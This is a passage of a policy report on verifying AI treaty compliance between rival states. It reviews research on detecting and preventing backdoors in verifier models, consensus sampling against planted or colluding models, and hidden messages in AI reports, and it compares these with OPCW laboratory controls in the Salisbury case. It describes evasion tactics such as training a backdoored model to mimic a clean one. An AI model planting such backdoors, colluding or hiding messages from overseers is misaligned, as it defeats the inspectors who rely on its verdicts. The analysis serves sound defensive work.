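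Random checks are more likely to catch an attacker who has to tamper repeatedly. Jia and colleagues think this is likely to be necessary, because later training tends to erase a backdoor that the server doesn't renew. If the server tampered with ten of the 45 stretches, nine random checks would have about a 92% chance of including at least one of them.

### Colluding servers and bad data

The method needs at least six honest servers, because fewer would give the statistical test too few distances to work well. With six, accuracy was over 95% whether they made up 75% or 27% of the servers. With five servers in total, the researchers had to replace the test with a cruder rule whose threshold they admit was arbitrary.

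They also assume that malicious servers don't collude. To test collusion, Jia and colleagues simulated three providers that each did the same job five times. One provider was malicious and returned five identical backdoored models. The method still detected the tampering, because the ten honest results formed 45 pairs and the five copies formed only ten.

If there were as many colluding servers as honest ones, their copies would form the tightest group, and the method would probably flag the honest servers. Two rival states would be in this position, because each state's servers would agree among themselves and counting servers could not show whose results were honest.

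State A could avoid the problem by repeating the stretches on its own computers. It could then compare state B's result with results it knew were honest. This might satisfy state A, but any third state that doubted both sides would have to repeat the stretches itself.

The comparison also can't reveal a problem that all the servers share. Suppose the two states pool their recordings, and state B contributes some that contain a ripple and are mislabeled "inference". Every honest server would then learn the backdoor, and the copies would agree. The method checks whether a server followed the instructions, so the states would have to check the data separately.

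It is also limited to classifiers, because the distance measure works only for models that choose from a list of answers, such as a verifier that outputs "training" or "inference". Jia and colleagues know of no suitable measure for models that write text.

### Judging finished models

State B may refuse to let anyone see its training run and hand over only the finished verifier. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Detector*, tested a method for a client who orders the same model from two suppliers and suspects that one or both have planted a backdoor:

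1. The client searches for a small change to the input that pushes a model strongly towards one answer and also makes the internal activity of the two models as different as possible. Such a change may be a backdoor's trigger.
2. It trains both models a little further on clean examples and tries the same change again. If the change now works at least 20 percentage points less often, the client concludes that the model had a backdoor.

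The second step is needed because clean models also have weak points where a small change flips the answer. Further training on clean data usually weakens a backdoor more than it weakens these natural weak points. In six tests on different models, the first step alone wrongly flagged 10% to 30% of the clean models, and adding the second step reduced this to zero.

On small image classifiers, the method detected 97.5% to 100% of cases, with at most 5% false alarms. On models that combine images and text, it detected 90% to 95%, with at most 10% false alarms. The samples were small, with only ten clean and ten backdoored models per attack in the second group. A single test on ten clean models can't produce some of the reported rates, such as 5% false alarms, so these may be averages over several tests.

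Wang and colleagues assume that the suppliers don't know how the test works and don't interfere with it. This assumption seems very unlikely to hold if the suppliers are rival states, which would have negotiated the test.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) allows for a supplier that knows the test. In its scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as an ordinary customer and orders a model, specifying the data and the training procedure. The authority looks for *semantic* backdoors, which are triggered by a natural kind of input from outside the task instead of a hidden pattern. For example, a model that recognises animals and vehicles might label all pictures of fruit as "horse". Under a treaty, the trigger might be recordings from a type of machine missing from the agreed training data.

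The authority trains its own pool of 14 clean and 14 backdoored models on computers it trusts. It scores each model by its median distance from the clean models and sets the threshold that best separates the clean models from the backdoored ones. It classifies the supplier's model as backdoored if the model's score is above the threshold.

On two collections of photographs, the best settings correctly classified all 28 models in the pool as backdoored or clean when the authority compared each model with the others. In these tests, the authority had ordered models trained to resist small changes to the images, which made the backdoored ones easier to identify.

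Berta and colleagues then let the supplier try to evade detection. The supplier first trained a clean model, then trained the backdoored one to copy its outputs on ordinary images. This made comparing models on ordinary images much less effective. It worked better to generate images that the suspect model confidently put in a class but that looked unlike the training examples of that class. For a model with the fruit backdoor, this produced images that looked like fruit but that the model classified as horses. On a test set of 25 clean and 25 backdoored models, some of which used the evasive training, the authority was right about 84% of the time with a pool of 28 models and 86% with a pool of 180.

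Building the pool costs roughly 100 times as much as training one model, though the authority can reuse it as long as the task stays secret. A supplier that suspects a test can behave well on that order. A treaty body would lose the advantage of secrecy, since state B would know who wanted the verifier. The body could still use a pool to judge the real verifier, but only if state B disclosed its data and procedure. A high score would be weak evidence of bad faith, because a supplier that cut training short to save money could get one too.

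| Method | What the checker sees | What it relies on | Result against a maker who knew the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Models from repeated stretches of training | Known data and procedure, at least six honest servers | All the tested attempts at evasion failed |
| Wang and colleagues | Two finished models | A sample of clean data, suppliers that don't know the test | Not tested |
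| Berta and colleagues | One finished model | Known data and procedure, the checker's own pool | 84% to 86% of models classified correctly |

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

These experiments show that the known attacks leave traces, but a more skilled attacker may leave none. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about a dishonest trainer who keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can slightly alter any input so that the model gives the answer the trainer wants.

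Their first result covers every classifier. The trainer can build a backdoored version that looks the same as the original to anyone without the key. Even if they can try as many inputs as they like on both, they cannot feasibly find one on which the two differ. "Feasibly" here means with computing that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, a standard assumption in cryptography.

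The second result is stronger because it holds even when inspectors have the training data and all the model's weights, but it covers only two simple training methods, both of which start from randomly chosen features. The trainer can follow the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. No feasible test can then tell the backdoored model from a clean one, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers and computer scientists believe.

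For models of the second kind, no threshold on the distance from a clean pool could reveal a backdoor, because any feasible measure would give the same results for clean and backdoored models. The first result means that control cases can't expose such a backdoor either, however many the organisers prepare.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that backdoors of the first kind can survive further training. Wang and colleagues' second step clears a model if the suspicious change still works after further training, so it would wrongly clear a model with such a backdoor.

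The first result doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from inspectors who read the model's weights, and the second hasn't been extended to all the ways developers train large networks. Both results are about finding the backdoor before anyone uses it. Once state B uses it, its verifier will probably disagree visibly with the honest ones, though state A couldn't tell whether the disagreement came from tampering or an honest mistake. In the construction with signatures, even someone who had collected several triggered inputs couldn't use them to make a new one, so state A couldn't demonstrate the backdoor by triggering it on a new input.

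### Preventing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that users need defences that don't depend on detection. One is a mathematical proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, since tampering with those alone was enough to compromise the model in the second result.

Rival states could produce the random numbers together. Each state picks a number and gives the other a sealed copy, so neither can change its number later. They then open both copies and use the sum of the numbers, reduced to a fixed range. The result is random if at least one state chose its number at random, so neither needs to trust the other. Jia and colleagues' method removes part of the same risk, because the client chooses the starting weights.

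Such proofs currently take much more computing than the training they verify. They are also enough only when the trainer follows someone else's instructions. If state B contributes its own design and data, a proof that it followed its own procedure doesn't show that the procedure is trustworthy. Goldwasser and colleagues leave this harder case open.

Another defence is to add random noise to every input before the model processes it. In the treaty case, noise could mask a faint ripple in a power recording. This works if the organisers know how large the ripple can be. If state B knows how much noise they will add, it can use a stronger ripple, and beyond some point the noise needed to mask it would also make the verdicts on ordinary recordings unreliable.

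### Releasing only answers that several models support

A treaty body could also accept that one verifier may contain a backdoor and limit that verifier's influence on the verdict. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a way to do this with any set of models whose output probabilities are available. The method releases an answer only if enough of the models could plausibly have given it, and otherwise it gives no answer.

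The user has *k* models and assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, without knowing which. The user also sets the number of rounds, *R*. Each round works as follows:

1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Look up the probability that every model gives to this answer.
3. Divide the average of the *s* smallest probabilities by the average of all *k*. Release the answer with this probability and stop.
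4. Otherwise, start another round. After *R* rounds without a release, give no answer.

Step 3 always accepts an answer if all models give it the same probability. It rarely accepts an answer if only one model gives it a high probability, because the other models' low values reduce the average of the *s* smallest probabilities.

The proof that this limits the harm is short. For an answer *y*, let *f(y)* be the average probability across all *k* models and *g(y)* the average of the *s* smallest. A round draws *y* with probability *f(y)* and releases it with probability *g(y)*/*f(y)*, so

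chance that a round releases y = f(y) × g(y)/f(y) = g(y)

Now take any set of bad answers. The procedure has at most *R* chances to release one of them, so the probability that it does is at most *R* times the sum of *g(y)* over the bad answers. For each answer, the *s* smallest probabilities can't have a higher average than the probabilities of the *s* safe models. Therefore

chance of a bad answer ≤ R × average chance of a bad answer among the s safe models

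The other *k* − *s* models don't appear in this limit, so it holds whatever their makers do. It also holds for each individual input, including those with a trigger. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than *k* − *s* models to get around it.

### A verdict with one planted verifier

Suppose three verifiers judge a site that complies with the treaty. Two honest ones give "violation" a probability of 0.1, and a planted one gives it 0.95 because its maker wants a false accusation. The treaty body assumes that two of the three are safe (*s* = 2) and allows two rounds (*R* = 2).

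| Answer | Probabilities | Average of all three | Average of the two smallest | Chance of release once drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 0.10, 0.10, 0.95 | 0.383 | 0.100 | 26% |
| Compliant | 0.90, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.617 | 0.475 | 77% |

Each round releases "violation" with probability 0.1 and "compliant" with probability 0.475, which leaves 0.425 for no release. The second round takes place only after the first has released nothing, so the total for each answer is its probability in one round multiplied by 1.425:

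- "violation": 0.1 × 1.425 = 14%
- "compliant": 0.475 × 1.425 = 68%
- no answer: 0.425² = 18%

The wrong verdict here is "violation". The two safe verifiers give it an average probability of 10%, so the limit is 2 × 10% = 20%, and the actual 14% is below it.

The table compares this result with two other cases.

| Third verifier's probability of "violation" | Violation | Compliant | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
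| 0.10 (honest) | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 14% | 68% | 18% |
| 1.00 | 14.5% | 65% | 20% |

The planted verifier raises the chance of a false accusation by at most four or five percentage points. Its larger effect is that the procedure often gives no answer. If the treaty body had taken its answer from a randomly chosen verifier, the chance of a false accusation would have been 38%.

The same thing happens if state B has cheated and plants a verifier to clear itself. If the three verifiers give "violation" probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, the procedure returns "violation" 72.5% of the time, "compliant" 7% and no answer 20%. If the treaty counted no answer as an acquittal, state B would escape 27% of the time. The treaty should therefore require an inspection when the procedure returns no answer. It should also forbid running the procedure again on the same recording, because that amounts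 to raising *R* and so raises the limit on bad answers.

For a yes-or-no verdict from three verifiers, a simpler rule does slightly better here. The treaty body could take the median of the three probabilities, which is 0.1 with or without the planted verifier. Kalai and colleagues start from this idea. But the median protects against planted verifiers only if most of the verifiers are honest, while consensus sampling's limit on bad answers holds even for *s* = 1.

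With one verifier from each state, only *s* = 1 is available. For the dispute of 0.95 against 0.05 that opened this report, two rounds would return "violation" 9.5% of the time, "compliant" 9.5% and no answer 81%. The procedure would therefore rarely give a verdict, right or wrong, and either state could force this outcome whenever it wished.

If the safe verifiers are in the majority, Kalai and colleagues can also put an upper limit on how often the procedure gives no answer. The limit depends on the *overlap* of the safe verifiers, which is the sum of the smaller of their two probabilities for each answer. In the example, the overlap is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, so with one planted verifier the chance of no answer is at most (1 − 1/2)² = 25%. The actual chance was 18%.

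None of these guarantees helps against mistakes that honest verifiers share. If a new chip leads both safe verifiers to give "violation" a probability of 0.95, the limit on the probability of a wrong verdict exceeds 100%. Consensus sampling also suppresses a lone verifier that is right. Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback because a model that looks uniquely good may be the malicious one. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers that the US standards agency adopted. They write that it had looked like the best-designed option but turned out years later to contain a National Security Agency backdoor.

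### Hidden messages in reports

Consensus sampling is more useful when verifiers write reports, because a report can carry hidden information. A verifier that state A built to inspect state B's data centre could hide secrets about the centre in the wording of an innocent-looking report. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that no one can detect a well-hidden message by reading such a report. But the model that wrote it gives that exact text a much higher probability than an ordinary model would, and consensus sampling uses this difference.

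Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images. For each of 30 prompts, they used two ordinary sources and one that hid a made-up 20-digit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would have released a picture with a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never released one. It gave no answer for 37% of prompts with one round, and answered every prompt with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of releasing hidden numbers could still be as high as 12%. The attack was also simple, because the malicious source always produced the same picture for a given prompt. The researchers call the test a sanity check.

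They also prove that a single answer can leak at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits, or about 1.6 bits for two rounds. The leaks add up, so a thousand such answers could reveal up to about 1,600 bits.

Honest language models rarely give similar probabilities to the same long text, because each phrases things differently. For free-form reports, their probabilities may overlap so little that the procedure almost never gives an answer. Kalai and colleagues suggest tightly specified outputs, so a treaty could require verifiers to fill in a short form with fixed options instead of writing an essay.

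### Replacing "no answer" with a verdict

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises consensus sampling for abstaining too often and for being vulnerable when an attacker controls the unsafe models. If those models give good answers very low probabilities, the procedure releases good answers less often but still releases bad answers at the usual rate. The planted verifier in the example did this by giving "compliant" a probability of only 0.05. The proven limit on bad answers still holds, but a larger share of the released answers may be bad.

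The paper proposes a variant called reliable consensus sampling, which always gives an answer. It runs the same *R* rounds but keeps the candidates it rejects. If no round releases an answer, it takes up to *s* of the candidates that came closest to release. For each, it adds up the *n* − *s* largest of the probabilities assigned by the *n* models, then returns the candidate with the highest sum.

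The researchers compared the two methods in simulations. They took the safe models' probabilities from real language models and created the unsafe ones by altering those probabilities. They report the share of runs that ended with an answer from a safe model and the share with no answer. The rest of the runs must have ended with an answer from an unsafe model:

| Setting | Method | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | No answer |
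|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half of the models unsafe | Consensus sampling | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| | Reliable version | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| | Reliable version | 68% | 32% | 0% |

The criticism is partly right. When the unsafe models colluded, about nine in ten of the answers that consensus sampling gave came from them. But the reliable version released answers from unsafe models about twice as often overall. The reliable version looks five times safer in the paper's summary because the paper's safety measure counts giving no answer as a failure. The measure is also based only on which model an answer came from, and an unsafe model can give a harmless answer.

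The proof for the new method adds a term to the limit on bad answers, equal to the chance that all *R* rounds fail multiplied by the chance that the final choice is bad. The researchers treat this term as negligible when there are many rounds. In their simulations, however, consensus sampling gave no answer in 72% to 83% of runs, and the new method has to make its final choice in exactly those runs.

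The example with three verifiers shows how this can go wrong. All rounds fail 18% of the time, and the new method then chooses between the rejected candidates. With *s* = 2, it compares only the largest probability for each answer, which is 0.95 for "violation" and 0.90 for "compliant". It therefore returns "violation" whenever at least one of the two rejected candidates was "violation". The planted verifier can cause this just by being more confident than the honest ones. In total, the new method returns "violation" for the innocent site 30% of the time, compared with 14% for the original method.

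A chatbot that refuses to answer three quarters of the time would be useless, so its developer might reasonably prefer the new method. A treaty body should keep the original rule, because it can send an inspector when it gets no answer, and a false accusation or a false clearance would probably do more damage than the visit.

Another proposal from the same paper may suit a treaty better. If a released answer turns out to be bad, the method finds the model that gave it the highest probability and stops using that model for similar tasks. In the simulations, about 90% of the models it identified were unsafe. A treaty body could apply the rule after each inspection, but it shouldn't exclude a verifier because of one wrong verdict. If a new chip misleads all the honest verifiers, the one that gave the wrong answer the highest probability may just be the most confident.

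## Chemical weapons laboratories: hidden control samples and the Salisbury dispute

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that its member states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, already depends on laboratories that belong to rival states. The laboratories it may ask to analyse evidence include military ones in Russia, China, Pakistan and the United States. Any of them could make a mistake, or receive a sample that incriminates its own government.

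### Dividing the sample

According to an OPCW poster, inspectors divide a sample into eight portions where they collect it. They give one to the inspected state as a reference, use two on site and set aside five for outside laboratories. If outside analysis is needed, at least two independent laboratories receive portions. The main instrument separates a mixture into its components and records their masses, which chemists compare with a database of about 5,000 compounds.

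Every laboratory receives part of the same sample, so disagreements between them can't be due to different samples. The inspected state can also have its own portion tested if it doubts the result. Errors are still possible, and the poster lists false positives, which wrongly indicate a banned chemical, among the biggest challenges because of their political consequences.

### A trial run in 2003

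In early 2003, the OPCW tested the route to the outside laboratories. A laboratory in Singapore prepared a liquid to play the part of the *authentic sample*, the evidence collected at an inspection. The OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) records what happened next:

1. The team leader divided and sealed the liquid in Singapore, and described its appearance and composition to the OPCW's own laboratory over a secure line.
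2. While the liquid was in transit, the OPCW laboratory prepared two look-alikes. The *control sample* contained a known chemical from the treaty's lists (a "scheduled" chemical), and the *blank* contained none. Chemists checked both with three techniques.
3. Five vials of the liquid arrived. Staff checked the seals and weights, stored two vials, and packed three containers with one vial each of the liquid, the control and the blank. The three vials looked the same.
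4. Laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States each received a container and had 14 days to report.
5. The OPCW laboratory, which knew what each vial was, compared the reports.

All three laboratories identified the chemical in the control and reported nothing in the blank. They also found the same scheduled chemical in the Singapore liquid, but one laboratory reported a second scheduled chemical after strongly concentrating the sample.

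The most likely reason for this disagreement is sensitivity, because concentrating a sample reveals traces that other laboratories would miss. The OPCW had set the lower limit for reporting at 1 to 10 parts per million, but its account doesn't establish whether the extra chemical was really there. The laboratory reported the blank as clean, which makes contamination less likely if it concentrated the blank just as strongly. AI verifiers could disagree for a similar reason if one state set a lower threshold for reporting a violation, so the treaty would have to specify the threshold.

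### Grades and suspensions

A laboratory must pass regular proficiency tests before it can receive authentic samples. The tests cover processing and analysing samples, recording who handled them, and reporting, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. Laboratories that qualify are called designated laboratories.

According to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory needs recognised accreditation to be designated, and it must have taken part in at least three of the last five tests. Its three most recent grades must be three As, or two As and a B. If a designated laboratory fails, the OPCW may suspend it or withdraw its designation, and sends it no authentic samples in either case.

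In March 2026 there were 29 designated laboratories in 24 states, of which four were under suspension. The OPCW's note doesn't name those four, but exactly four laboratories have grades that break the rule:

| Laboratory | Last three grades, oldest first |
|---|---|
| Indian Institute of Chemical Technology | C, C, B |
| Chemical School, Japan | C, C, B |
| CBRN Area Control Centre, Poland | A, A, C |
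| Research and Innovation Center for CBRN Defense, Romania | D, C, B |

The Indian and Japanese laboratories had both received an A in 2023, and the Polish one had received two As before its C, so a laboratory with good grades can soon do worse.

### Which failures the hidden vials catch

Laboratories know when they are taking a proficiency test and can put their best chemists on it. The control and blank samples test them during a real case. Failing to find the chemical in the control would show that a laboratory can miss a chemical, and reporting a chemical in the blank would show that it can produce false positives.

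The vials also make lying risky. Suppose a laboratory finds chemicals in both the authentic sample and the control, and wants to protect its government by reporting that the authentic sample is clean. If it can't tell the two apart, it has an even chance of reporting the control as clean instead and exposing itself. A laboratory that wants to incriminate an innocent state faces the same odds, because the authentic sample and the blank are both clean and it has to guess which one to report as containing chemicals.

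This protection disappears if the laboratory can guess which vial is which. Once newspapers have named the suspected chemical, the vial that contains it is probably the authentic one, and the laboratory can suppress that finding without failing the control. Organisers could prevent this by putting the suspected chemical in the control too, but they would need to know which chemical to expect and have a supply of it.

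The other laboratories would still report the chemical, so dividing the sample reveals a disagreement when a single laboratory lies, even if the controls don't detect the lie. The organisers would still have to find out who was right.

### The claim about BZ

On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, his daughter Yulia and a police officer in the English city of Salisbury. Skripal was a former Russian military intelligence officer who had been convicted of spying for Britain. The British defence laboratory at Porton Down identified the agent as a novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. On 12 March the prime minister, Theresa May, told parliament that Russia was highly likely to be responsible.

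Britain asked the OPCW for technical assistance, and an OPCW team visited from 21 to 23 March to collect environmental and blood samples. On 12 April the OPCW published its *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018). The summary confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and noted its high purity, as McLeish recounts in *The Skripal case*.

Two days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed to have a confidential report from the Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland. He dated it to 27 March, according to RFE/RL. He said the samples contained traces of BZ, a drug that temporarily incapacitates people, and of its precursor, a chemical used to make it. He also said that BZ had been in service with American, British and other NATO forces but never with Soviet or Russian ones. TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts’ conclusions on Salisbury case omitted* (2018)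 reports that Russia asked why the OPCW had left the finding out.

*Novichok between opinion and fact*, on the arms-control blog The Trench, notes that Lavrov also said the laboratory had found the nerve agent, so his complaint was that the OPCW had withheld a second finding. The blog also points out that he wrongly called BZ a nerve agent and that the Soviet Union had its own variant of BZ.

OPCW Director-General Ahmet Üzümcü replied on 18 April at a meeting of the Executive Council, a body of member states. His *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) explains that a BZ precursor called 3Q was in the control sample prepared by the OPCW laboratory and had nothing to do with the samples collected in Salisbury. Two designated laboratories had reported it, as they should have, and the OPCW's report included their findings. The laboratories had found no other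 chemical.

If this is right, an accurate laboratory report would have listed 3Q. The laboratory would not have been told which vial was the control, so someone who saw only its report could have thought 3Q was found in Salisbury. But this doesn't explain Lavrov's claim about BZ itself. The Swiss delegation said that its laboratory would not have used the words he quoted in a report, and McLeish also doubts that the quotation was genuine. Lavrov may have repeated a mistaken reading of a leaked document or deliberately misrepresented it, but the public record doesn't show which.

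### What Britain and Russia argued

Peter Wilson, Britain's ambassador to the OPCW, defended the analysis in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Peter Wilson* (2018). He said that OPCW staff had used only their own equipment and kept a record of everyone who handled the samples. Two laboratories had analysed the environmental samples and two others the biomedical ones. All four had found the nerve agent, and none had found BZ in a sample from Salisbury.

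Wilson acknowledged that neither the British nor the OPCW analysis identified the country or laboratory that had made the agent. Britain blamed Russia on other grounds, citing the Soviet novichok programme, intelligence that Russia had produced small quantities within the past decade, Russia's record of assassinations, and its motive for attacking a former officer who had spied for Britain.

Russia denied any involvement. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, its ambassador, Shulgin (2018), argued that several countries had worked on such agents and that the OPCW's report neither used the name "Novichok" nor showed that the agent came from Russia. On 4 April the Council had voted down Russia's proposal for a joint investigation, with only six votes in favour. Shulgin said that Russia would not accept any conclusions until its experts had access to the victims, the analytical data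 and all of Britain's information on the case.

The two governments therefore agreed that the chemistry did not show where the agent came from, but they disagreed about who had seen the data. Shulgin said the OPCW had given the chemical and spectral analysis only to London. Wilson said every member state had received the same uncut report as Britain, and Üzümcü said the OPCW does not share the laboratories' full reports with member states. Both statements contradict Shulgin's, but outsiders can't check who received what.

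The OPCW's *Salisbury Documents* provides the public summary, Üzümcü's remarks and many national statements. The full report went to governments but not to the public, and the laboratories' own reports remain confidential. After two more people were poisoned in nearby Amesbury that summer, the OPCW (2018) reported that the chemical was the same as in Salisbury. A sample of it was 97–98% pure.

### Why competent laboratories did not settle the dispute

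After the Council meeting, Viktor Kholstov, who headed a Russian government centre for the chemical and biological weapons treaties, rejected Üzümcü's explanation. Interfax's *Russia to keep working with OPCW to clarify presence of BZ agent* quotes him as asking why the OPCW would test laboratories it had already certified, and why it would add this particular chemical to samples in a criminal case.

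The 2003 exercise shows why certified laboratories still need controls. A certificate shows that a laboratory did well in the past, while a control checks its equipment, methods and staff on the case at hand. The 2003 procedure calls for a scheduled chemical or one of its breakdown products as the control, which leaves many options, and the published statements give no reason for choosing 3Q. If the control is unrelated to the suspected agent, organisers would notice it in the wrong vial, but it looks like a rival explanation if the result leaks.

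The control results are evidence that the two laboratories could find and identify a chemical, but the public has only the organisers' word that the vial with 3Q was the control. In principle, a dishonest organiser could wait for the results and then call an inconvenient sample the control. I know of no evidence that the OPCW did so, and its explanation fits its long-standing procedure. But agreement between the laboratories can't rule it out, because they all received their vials from the same organiser. Agreement also wouldn't reveal tampering that happened before a sample was divided, because every laboratory would make the same error.

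One remedy would be to write down which code belongs to which vial before dispatch, give several states sealed copies of the list, and have them open the copies once all the results were in. This would have let Russia check the claim about 3Q for itself. The list wouldn't prove that the other vials came from Salisbury, which depends on seals, records and witnesses at the point of collection. In 2003, an OPCW confidentiality officer and the facilitator of the member states' talks on sample handling watched vials being repacked.

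Grades don't measure honesty either. Both Russian laboratories on the 2026 list had straight As from 2023 to 2025. One of them belongs to the State Scientific Research Institute of Organic Chemistry and Technology, apparently the institute whose Shikhany branch developed the novichoks, according to Wilson. That laboratory could be excellent at analysis whether or not this is true.

A more recent case lacked outside checks because one side controlled the whole process. In *Preparation for the use of toxic chemicals by special services of Ukraine* (2025), the Russian Federation reports that it found 18 tubes of brown liquid in a village in the Donetsk region. Its security service sealed them on 3 May, and a defence ministry laboratory, apparently the other Russian one on the list, divided them on 22 May. The laboratory compared a sample with a blank and with standard solutions, and identified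 chloropicrin and chloroacetophenone, both toxic irritants.

These comparisons are a good check that the instrument worked. But the chemists were apparently not working blind, and the tubes had come from one side in the war, so Kyiv would have little reason to accept the result. Russia asked the OPCW for technical assistance under the same clause that Britain had used in 2018. The Salisbury analysis was stronger mainly because an international team collected the samples itself.

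### The price of secrecy

The OPCW doesn't disclose which laboratories work on a case. According to TASS, the OPCW's press office said that secrecy agreements protect the integrity of the analysis. Secrecy presumably makes it harder for governments to pressure a laboratory, or to dismiss its result because of the country where the laboratory is located.

In April 2018, the Spiez laboratory, which was at the centre of Lavrov's claim, could not refute it because, a spokesman said, its contract did not allow it to confirm or deny anything. Tsoy reports that the laboratory posted a message on the day of the claim, saying that only the OPCW could comment on the assertion but that it had no doubt Porton Down had identified a novichok. This supported the British finding but did not address BZ. On 16 April the OPCW again declined to name any laboratories, and the explanation about 3Q came only on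 18 April, four days after the claim.

That was partly policy. Üzümcü told the Council that his staff would not respond publicly to statements by individual governments and would use Council meetings instead. The laboratories' reports stayed confidential even after his answer. The Moscow Times (2018) reports that Russia's foreign ministry called the denial disputable and demanded all the available data.

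The OPCW probably could have answered sooner without naming a laboratory. The control's contents have to stay secret only until the last laboratory reports, and the results were in by 12 April. The laboratories' identities need protection for much longer, because the same laboratories will work on later cases. A treaty on AI could require the organisers to publish the answers to the control cases as soon as every verifier has given its verdict. Those cases could not be reused, but outsiders could check them before a misleading leak spread.

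### From vials to verifiers

Much of the OPCW's procedure would carry over to AI verifiers. Organisers could send the same recording to several verifiers, hide recordings of known activity among the real ones, and suspend any verifier that failed. The same limits would also apply. Passing the controls would show competence only on similar cases, and rivals would still have to trust whoever prepared the controls.

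The biggest difference is that a power recording can be copied perfectly and sent anywhere at once. In 2003, the laboratories depended on five small vials, and the last container took a week to travel from the OPCW laboratory to California. With a recording, every state could keep a copy, confirm that all the copies are identical, and recheck the disputed verdict years later. Organisers could also run hundreds of control cases, while the 2003 containers had room for one control each, though the number needed depends on how rare a failure they want to catch.

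Copying a recording doesn't show that the original is genuine. If state B feeds its meter a false signal, every state will hold a copy of a false recording, so the seals and witnesses would have to protect the meter.

Copying also makes controls easier to spoil. A state that obtains last year's control recordings can train its verifier to get them right, whereas a chemist who learns that last year's control contained 3Q still has to find this year's chemical. The organisers would therefore need new recordings each time.

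Making convincing controls would be harder too. The OPCW could imitate the Singapore liquid from a description, but a control recording would have to be indistinguishable to a verifier from a recording of a real site, and the organisers may not have state B's chips. They also would not always have a right answer to compare with, because whether fine-tuning counts as training, unlike the identity of 3Q, depends on the treaty's wording.

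The OPCW can plausibly hide which laboratories it used because it has 25 to choose from, not counting the four under suspension. Anonymity would hardly work if two states each supplied one verifier, because everybody would know whose verdict was whose.

Organisers could control the information that reaches a model better than the information that reaches a laboratory. Chemists can read in a newspaper which poison to expect, but a copy of a verifier on an isolated computer receives only what the organisers give it, so they could remove the site's name and location from every case. State B could still identify the site to its verifier by adding a faint ripple to its data centre's power supply, which would appear in the recording.

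## Rival AI inspectors: sorting the causes of a disputed verdict

An organising body can hide a site's name from the verifiers only if every state hands its verifier to that body. No such body exists for AI, and proposals for AI inspectors differ on who should build and run them.

### What researchers and governments have proposed

Scher and Thiergart's "Evaluations Bot" comes closest to a complete AI inspector. Two states would together design this AI system, which would test one state's model and tell the other only whether the model has a certain property. They think it would be very useful but depends on favourable developments in AI technology. They also note that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so a bot that both states trusted could still miss a dangerous ability.

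If rival states build an inspector together, one of them could plant a backdoor in it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn of this risk for jointly developed infrastructure in general, though they still rank verification research among the areas best suited to cooperation between rivals. A backdoor would do more damage in a shared inspector than in one state's own verifier. If state B tampers with its own verifier, the verdict will differ from state A's and somebody will investigate, but a shared inspector leaves no second verdict to compare. Examining the inspector together might not help, because some backdoors escape every feasible test.

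Alternatively, each state could do its own checking. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has the United States and China each run an independent verification effort. Bilateral arms control has usually worked this way. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) counted 61 verification mechanisms in bilateral agreements, and in 58 of them the parties inspected each other. International bodies ran only 21% of all mechanisms, bilateral or not, but they carried out 9 of the 13 verifications in which one party challenged another's compliance. The counts are small, but they suggest that two rivals would start with separate verifiers and might want a third party once the verdicts differed.

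Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines a secretariat that the United States and China govern together. AI laboratories and cloud providers would send it tamper-evident records of chip use. The secretariat would compare these records with lists of known chips and request access to a site if the evidence suggested a breach. AI would help with the monitoring but wouldn't give the verdict. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that an agency for AI would probably share a weakness of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which depends on the consent of its members and can't enforce anything alone.

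Governments have done much less. The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit the same month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

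Presidents Trump and Xi have also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. That agreement appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The incident channel also needs more work, because the two governments must first agree on which incidents to report, as the analyst Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. None of these official steps uses an AI verifier.

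### One dispute and what each cause predicts

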